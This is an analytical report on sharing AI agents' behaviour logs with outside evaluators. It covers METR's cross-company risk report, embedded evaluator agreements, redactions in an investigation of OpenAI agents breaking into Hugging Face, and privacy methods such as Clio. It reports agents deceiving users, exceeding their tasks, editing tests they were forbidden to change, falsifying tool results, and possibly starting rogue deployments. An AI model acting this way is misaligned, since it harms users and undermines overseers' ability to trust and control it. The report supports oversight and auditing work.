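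The main objection is that the repository would be an extremely attractive target, because it would hold several companies' chains of thought and perhaps their customers' text. Evaluators' systems can be breached. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own in August. In one, a researcher had put an AI-written app on a publicly reachable machine, and a fault in the app silently switched off its login check. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account. METR believes they got no sensitive information but acknowledges that they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output. A store of raw transcripts from every leading developer would need much stricter security than a research group normally has.

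If developers release their logs publicly, outsiders don't need to trust a custodian, and a sceptic can redo the whole analysis. Public release suits benchmark runs, which contain no private conversations. For customer traffic, developers would have to remove so much text that readers might not be able to tell what the customer asked for. Developers could also release only their best-behaved runs without outsiders knowing.

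### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest cross-company assessment to date. It examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and no company had to open its customer logs. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

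Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its systems were improving. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, the evidence METR received included existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

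METR produced many of the transcripts it studied by testing the models itself. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also drew on the companies' accounts of how their monitoring worked and on its three weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

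METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether one with worse results dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note.

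METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, even though its access to all four companies' models and their raw reasoning put it in an unusually good position to make them. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

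Reporting only on the industry as a whole was probably necessary to get four rivals to take part. A company that expected to come last could otherwise have withdrawn silently, leaving a report that covered only the companies with less to fear. Replacing names with code letters might not have hidden the companies' identities well, because there were only four and they publish a good deal about their models. But an industry-wide report is little help to a bank choosing between two coding agents, and it lets a company that neglects its monitoring go unidentified.

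### The 44 incidents

The assessment also drew on 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their sources.

| Source | Incidents | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of models the companies shared | 18 | A quick review of the cheating METR had found |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent's search of public documents |
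| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Participating companies, anonymously | 2 | The companies told METR |

METR took 18 incidents from test runs in its own work and 24 from public documents, and it believes most of those 24 happened in real use. It left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. It scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

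These figures provide very little evidence about which company's agents behave worst. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents because it described that many in its system cards in enough detail for METR to use. Google and Meta account for none, which could mean that their agents behave better, that the companies look less hard for incidents or that they publish less. If buyers treated the list as a ranking, every developer would have a reason to write shorter system cards.

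The published results of METR's own tests can't fill this gap. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and listed the 18 it considered most interesting after an ad hoc review. A table showing each company's number of attempts and cheats on the same tests would have been far more useful for comparison. METR also warns that companies may have missed much worse incidents or not disclosed them.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its *Updates*, which run to 5 November, don't mention a second report, but they don't list the first one either, so a repeat may still be under way.

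### What developers share with each other

Developers have occasionally examined each other's models without an outside evaluator. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a joint evaluation, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarised. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, looking for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

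Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among instructions, but did less well against jailbreaks. The Claude models' results on scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals, were especially good or bad depending on the test.

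Anthropic wrote prompts for OpenAI's models and recorded the replies, and OpenAI did the same with Claude. They did not exchange logs, so each company had transcripts of its own tests but learned nothing about what the other's customers had asked or what its internal agents had done. A rival has the expertise to run such tests and little reason to be lenient. But each company may have trained its models with its own tests in mind, which would give those models an advantage. The comparison would have been fairer if an outsider had run both companies' tests on all the models.

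The companies can also exchange information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, a standing industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

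The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. An incident report is a formal notice to a government body, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. The Forum thinks companies should generally share near misses and other early warnings voluntarily. It also argues that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

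Neither channel would produce a comparison of ordinary behaviour. A transcript that shows a new jailbreak fits the members' agreement, but the monthly rate of forbidden test edits doesn't clearly fit any of its three categories. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving monitors and evaluations, and the list doesn't include publishing comparisons of companies. Incident reports leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur. They also tend to lack detail. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting is not enough to understand incidents involving agents, because it relies largely on public information and so omits records such as the chain of thought.

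In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out what an outside investigator would need to do better. The Decoder lists the main requirements:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked
- interviews with staff
- permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count similar incidents during training

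For a deeper investigation, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators who visited OpenAI that summer had only part of this access.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand.

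Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

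The METR team still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of the models' architecture. The restriction on customer data matters most for behaviour logs. Even with employee-level access, METR can't open a transcript in which a paying customer told Claude to leave the tests alone. It could ask Anthropic's staff for totals, or look at internal runs by Anthropic's own programmers.

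Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank regulators assign the examiners and can compare what they find at several banks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators in the absence of uniform rules.

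Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of them argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, would have trouble meeting that condition because the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation, which Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead. METR separately proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and any limits on their access.

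### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
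| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of runs from training and testing, intermediate versions of the model, monitoring records | One large training run |
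| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting data on behaviour, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will test is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, which it can't judge without records of that use. It also gets results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that these results come with the rewards and, where available, the reasoning traces. Apollo could use both to check whether training had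 rewarded an agent that wrote about cheating in its reasoning.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish an employee's statement. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest.

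METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI admits that this scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI also plan a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope as of November. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six weeks of work with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

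Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each one different terms. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said it was retreating from Altman's promise. thezvi agrees that the evaluators get far less access than an employee, noting for example that they can't read internal Slack messages, but still thinks the partners are credible and the projects worthwhile. That seems right, since METR's sample of training runs, for instance, could show for the first time how often a behaviour occurred in a defined set of runs that OpenAI had not chosen because they showed signs of trouble.

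The agreements are less promising for comparing companies. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they don't cover customer traffic. METR will work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it will have access to one training run at OpenAI and broad access at Anthropic. The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

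If that rule applied to individuals, METR could send a separate team to each company. Nobody would read both companies' transcripts, but the teams could agree on a rubric beforehand, count the same behaviour in comparable internal runs and compare only the totals. That would be a small federated query, run by outsiders instead of company staff. If the rule applied to whole organisations, no evaluator could do this until one engagement had ended.

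### How much confidence each arrangement gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the best practice they saw in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

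Most of the arrangements in this section came after that paper, so placing them on the scale takes some judgement.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation | AAL-1 at most | Each tested the other's public models and saw little of the company behind them |
| Frontier Risk Report | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 | Covered whole companies and used non-public information, but relied partly on their accounts |
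| METR at Anthropic | Closest to AAL-2 | Broad access to systems and staff, without customer data |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Detailed records, but OpenAI agrees the questions and selects much of the material |

Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people recommending more auditing would also be doing it. They acknowledge that present arrangements are inadequate, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

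Standard terms would also make audits easier to compare. The levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit of one company, so two companies could both reach AAL-2 even if their auditors had counted different behaviours in different kinds of run. A buyer would then have two trustworthy reports and still not know which company's agent was less likely to alter the tests.

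## What do developers need to keep secret?

An evaluator comparing how often two companies' agents alter tests they were forbidden to change has to read records that each company hides from the other. Some of this material would be valuable to a rival, and some would only embarrass the company. A single transcript often contains both kinds.

Trade-secret law in most countries protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information doesn't qualify just because its release would be embarrassing. A record that an agent lied to a customer wouldn't help anyone build a better model, but the agent's reasoning as it planned the lie might.

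### What could a rival learn?

| In the log | Use to a rival | Claim to secrecy | Needed to judge risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chains of thought | Training data for its own model | Strong for whole transcripts, weak for short quotations | Yes, in full for the evaluator |
| Token budgets and run lengths | Clues to costs and to how long agents can work | Moderate, and weaker with time | Yes, but ranges are usually enough |
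| Training methods | A recipe to copy | Strong | To explain a behaviour, not to count it |
| Safeguard rules | Little, but attackers could evade them | Strong while the rules are in force | Yes, in detail for the evaluator |
| Customers' business | Customers' code and plans, and who buys what | Strong, but mostly the customers' own | Only the passages that bear on the behaviour |

Chains of thought are valuable because a company can train its model to imitate another company's, a technique called distillation. If the training examples contain the reasoning as well as the answers, the new model can copy the steps instead of having to work out how to reach the answers.

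Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can work with few examples. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. For a more direct comparison, published that January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one copy of an open model on outputs from its own R1 model and another copy by trial and error alone. The first copy solved about 73% of a set of competition problems, and the second solved 47%. Both results concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so distillation may be less effective for long agent tasks.

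Developers also have evidence that rivals want this material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some of these exchanges, users asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its answers. The figures are Anthropic's own and don't show how much the other companies' models improved.

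The transcripts that outsiders read at OpenAI contain billions of tokens, including the reasoning of an unreleased model. They would be a much richer source than a sentence or two in a published report, so OpenAI had a good reason to keep them on its premises and less reason to worry about such short excerpts.

A rival can use a run's length to roughly estimate what the run cost and how long the developer's agents can keep working usefully. Evaluators need run lengths to compare agents fairly. But a reader comparing two companies' agents probably needs to know only that both had budgets of, say, one to five million tokens.

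It is harder to disclose only part of a training method. An evaluator can count a model's forbidden edits without knowing how the developer trained it, but can't explain them without that knowledge. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. If an evaluator found that a particular reward had taught agents to cheat, it might be able to publish that finding without revealing the rest of the training method, but sometimes the reward would be the part most worth copying.

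The main reason to keep safeguard rules secret is that someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can write a request that gets past it. Readers of a comparison need to know only whether the filter was on, but the evaluator needs the rules to work out what the filter stopped.

Developers can choose to disclose their own secrets, but usually not their customers'. If an agent edits a bank's source code, for example, the code still belongs to the bank.

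### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI had to apply these distinctions in August 2026, when it reviewed the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. It had agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It returned redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report was published on the 26th.

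The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw quotations from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and any part they weren't sure they understood with angle brackets. They left out at least one passage because it wasn't among the thirty and they didn't trust themselves to paraphrase it. In that passage, an agent that had just found a better way to falsify tool results considered whether it could fake a success.

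The raw quotations are terse notes, such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", while the paraphrases are mostly smooth sentences. In one paraphrase, an agent asks whether an approach is "ethical and in scope for my task", but a reader can't tell whether the agent used the word "ethical". Paraphrasing therefore loses information that matters in a report about what agents knew and intended.

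It's hard to see how the limit protects OpenAI from distillation. The s1 researchers used 1,000 complete chains of reasoning, and another seventy snippets wouldn't come close to that. OpenAI may instead have worried that the wording reveals something about its training, since a model that writes in clipped notes may have learned to save tokens. That would be a better reason for the limit, but thirty quotations already show the style.

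OpenAI also removed quantities, replacing agents' mentions of their remaining budgets with labels such as "[large budget]". The name of the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments appears as "PHASEONE[big]", apparently because the agent had put its budget in its name. These labels work fairly well because readers can still see the point of the passages, which is that agents with little budget left were more likely to volunteer for risky experiments.

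Other redactions make the findings harder to check. OpenAI withheld details of how often the agents' containers reset and how the investigators timed the resets. The chart of resets may contain rounded counts, and the investigators deliberately don't say how they rounded them. From the resets they could time, they calculated that agents had lost 7.5% of their activity after finding the message board. They thought this was an overestimate and published 3 to 4% instead, but OpenAI redacted their reasons.

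The investigators' sample of 100 messages gives some support to the lower figure. Two of the messages came from periods lost to resets, and if the true loss were 7.5%, a random sample would contain two or fewer such messages only about 2% of the time. But the investigators couldn't explain why three other messages had no matching tool call. If resets caused those too, 7.5% would be quite plausible.

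OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. The public report still says that, as far as the investigators knew, nobody had built the model specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Readers can't judge from it whether OpenAI trains its commercial models in a similar way.

### What does "nothing important" mean?

The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful evidence because the investigators who wrote it saw the redacted material. They also explain that they use the statement to show whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. A less reassuring statement in a future report would therefore be a warning, provided the developer can't edit it.

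However, "our conclusions" covers only the seven agreed questions, which didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. Details of the training could therefore be essential to a regulator even if they were unimportant to these conclusions.

Readers can also easily miss the exception for redactions noted in the text. Someone who reads only the opening statement won't learn that the training context is missing, or that the reasons behind the estimate for resets are hidden. The statement concerns what OpenAI cut from the report, so it can't show whether OpenAI withheld other records. The investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts themselves were unredacted, though they saw no sign otherwise.

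Redaction aside, secrecy also made the report less certain because the investigators wrote much of it after leaving OpenAI's offices, without the transcripts. In one episode they added off site, an agent seems to have agreed to wreck its own task for an experiment. They couldn't confirm that the agent did so.

### The October dispute

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two anonymous sources told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

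Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal among technology companies, but their effect here depends on what counts as confidential. A person familiar with past dealings said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

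Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

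These replies are open to dispute. Anthropic's rule makes a new evaluator's first report its least independent, just when readers know least about the evaluator. OpenAI's position is less generous than it sounds, because a company that can redact anything non-public can remove nearly all the evidence for a finding without asking to approve the text. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, announced in November, explicitly allows for this. According to terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

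The companies also discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators work, to keep the evaluators from taking secrets to a rival. That might deter theft, but it would also let the company see which suspicions the evaluators were pursuing. Staff may also have their own reasons not to share information. thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, he thinks they could make others reluctant to talk.

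The proposed ban on evaluators working for two companies at once responds to a reasonable worry. An evaluator who has spent months with one company's training code will still remember it at the next, and might unintentionally reveal a useful idea.

But the ban would remove the person best placed to compare the two companies. Suppose agents at each company make 100 clear violations and 100 borderline ones in the same number of runs. If only the first company's evaluators count the borderline cases, they will report 200 violations and the second company's evaluators will report 100. A shared rubric would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Two human reviews of the airline benchmark disagreed about nine of its 50 tasks, and those tasks were far simpler than a million-token transcript.

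Teams normally settle such differences by labelling the same examples and discussing where they disagree. With a bar on sharing real transcripts, they would have to practise on invented ones. If one evaluator visited the companies in turn instead, it might compare one company's spring model with a rival's autumn model.

An evaluator also learns what to look for. Someone who had seen OpenAI's agents leave messages in a software repository would know to check another company's repositories for messages. That knowledge helps with safety and reveals very little about how to build a model. A narrower rule could let evaluators carry knowledge of failures between companies but forbid them to pass on training methods or to join a rival for some months afterwards. Accounting firms already audit competing companies, usually with separate teams and strict duties of confidentiality.

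### When rivals exchange data directly

Developers could skip the evaluator and give their logs directly to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something more limited in 2025, giving each other special access to their models for joint safety tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated to the tests. Regular comparisons would need an arrangement that could survive such disputes.

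Direct exchange may also breach antitrust law. Competitors may share some information, but US and EU law can forbid exchanges that make it easier for them to stop competing. Information about prices, costs, output and future plans is the most sensitive. Token budgets give clues about costs, the number of runs about sales, and tests of unreleased models about launch dates. The rate at which models made forbidden edits to tests last year reveals much less.

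Even that rate could weaken competition if the companies shared it only with each other. A developer that privately knew its rivals' agents were just as unreliable would have less reason to spend money on improving its own. Publishing the rates would strengthen competition, because customers could switch to the more reliable product.

A third party can collect the raw data, keep the sensitive parts to itself and release only the results. American regulators described a version of this that they considered safe for health-care companies, in guidance they withdrew in 2023. Under that guidance, a third party had to run the survey of prices or wages, using data more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter, so that nobody could identify any one company's data.

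Exchanges outside those limits weren't automatically illegal, but the limits suit AI poorly. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered only four companies. The bigger problem is that combined figures can't show which company's agents behave better. The better defence of a public comparison is that it helps customers choose and contains no prices, costs or plans.

Exchanging information through a third party can still be unlawful. Agri Stats collected detailed data from competing meat processors and sold them reports. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that the reports helped the processors compete less. To avoid similar suspicions, an AI evaluator could keep budgets and volumes to itself, return each company's detailed results only to that company, and publish the comparison to everyone at once.

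### Do the remedies work?

Tiered access is the most useful remedy for chains of thought. The evaluator reads everything, the developer receives a detailed private report, and the public gets a shorter one. OpenAI did this with its hundred quotations, and the investigators did it with their thirty. Its weakness is that the public has to trust the evaluator about whatever the shorter report leaves out.

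A more elaborate form also hides material from the evaluator. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the institute behind the four assurance levels. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run in a sealed computing environment on Google's side. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights then went into that environment, and a hardware check confirmed that the approved code was running. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

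The same method might work for logs, with the developer supplying transcripts and the evaluator supplying a secret rubric. The developer couldn't tailor its records to the rubric. But the evaluator couldn't open a transcript to check a strange result, as the investigators at OpenAI did with some of the passages their AI readers picked out. A technical solution also doesn't settle what the public may know. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

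Developers can release some secrets after a delay because those secrets lose their value over time. Publishing a filter rule is harmless once the developer has replaced it, and outsiders can learn little about a company's costs from a token budget that is two model generations old. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An evaluator could likewise publish its conclusions at once and the supporting numbers later. Delaying the conclusions would be a mistake, because customers may have moved to a newer model by the time the conclusions are published.

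Aggregate results protect transcripts well but can still reveal business figures. In the earlier federated query, Company E had 600 forbidden edits in 400,000 runs and Company F had 150 in 50,000. Even if the coordinator published only the combined totals, E could subtract its own numbers and work out F's exactly.

Withholding each company's number of runs doesn't fully solve this either, because anyone could calculate it from the published rate and its margin of error. With 400,000 runs, for example, E's rate of 0.15% would have a simple sampling margin of about 0.012 percentage points. The coordinator could avoid this by drawing 50,000 eligible runs at random from each company. Before allowing for the judge's errors, E's rate would then be 0.15% plus or minus 0.03 points and F's 0.30% plus or minus 0.05. The difference would still be clear, and neither margin would reveal how much business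 the company does.

Outsiders would still need to check how the company produced its totals. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how OpenAI has outside experts review its methods and run independent tests. In a similar review, experts could examine the rubric and the sampling without the company publishing any transcripts.

Agreed categories for redactions would be easy to adopt and would improve nearly every report. "Intellectual property" is too broad to be informative, and OpenAI used it for quotations, budgets, resets and training. A label such as "token count, replaced by a range" shows readers what is missing and lets them judge whether it matters. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already works on this principle.

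The practice is far from widespread. NPR found no standard for what evaluators' reports include or leave out, although several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions with questions about access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator, disclosed that it got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, although OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader who compares these figures can give the results less weight without learning any of OpenAI's secrets.

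The two sides can still disagree about whether a sentence belongs in a category, so an arbiter could read the full text and decide. The European Medicines Agency does something similar when it publishes the clinical reports behind new medicines. The manufacturer can propose redactions of commercially confidential information but has to justify them, and the agency decides which to accept.

For the Hugging Face report, an arbiter could have read the hidden reasons for cutting the reset estimate from 7.5% to 3–4% and told readers whether those reasons were sound. It would have had to work fast, because the last redactions arrived two days before publication. It would also need some power over the developer. Drug companies accept the European agency's decisions because they can't sell their medicines without going through its approval system, but an AI arbiter would have only whatever authority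 a contract or law gave it.

A customer's source code belongs to the customer, so even a powerful arbiter couldn't treat it as the developer's secret to disclose. Before a report could include a transcript from a bank, someone would have to get the bank's permission or remove enough detail that nobody could recognise the bank or the people mentioned.

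## How can logs be shared without exposing the people in them?

Software can delete names, email addresses and phone numbers from a transcript, but the remaining details may still identify someone. A user who mentions a small town, a rare illness and a job at a museum may be the only person who fits all three. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Most people used to be protected because following such clues through ordinary text took a skilled investigator hours, but language models with web search have made it easy.

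### Finding people without their names

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among the interviewees. A model first selected 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. Li checked the highest-rated matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

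In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and nine of the names seemed right. Neither study had the interviewees' real names to check against, so Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the agent try to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. These users weren't trying to hide their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for more careful users.

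The share of people identified is also much lower when most of the text reveals little about the speaker. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To test models on interviews where the correct identity was known, they generated 822 artificial ones from the public web pages of real people. The five best model configurations identified 47 to 48% of these. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified 85% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but an auditor could hardly rely on a transcript containing invented facts.

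Nobody ran these tests on coding agents' logs. Those logs may well be easier to trace to a person, since file paths often contain usernames and distinctive code may also appear in a public repository.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers can avoid releasing transcripts by publishing descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced, works in five main steps:

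1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio's designers call each question a facet.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then groups neighbouring answers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
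5. A model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that reveal too much.

The programmer's request to fix the December invoice test might become "fix a failing test in billing software" and end up in a cluster called "debug automated tests".

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories. Its accuracy on a similar set about harmful subjects was 84%. They also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and used a model to check for private information at each step. The model found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It had been correct on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples, so it was fairly reliable at detecting leaks, at least of the kinds its designers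 had thought of.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. These were real customer conversations, which the investigators at OpenAI never saw, but the three groups received only categories and counts. They also weren't looking for disobedient agents. METR, for example, is using a sample from Claude Code to study how much time coding agents save.

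Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the extra checks. Staff read every cluster description before release and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

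Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) posed a more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran a copy of Clio on their own machines and added malicious chats designed to make it reveal another user's secrets. Knowing only an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed more of them at once.

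Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. The risk seems small with three trusted partners, but it would grow if Anthropic opened the tool to many more.

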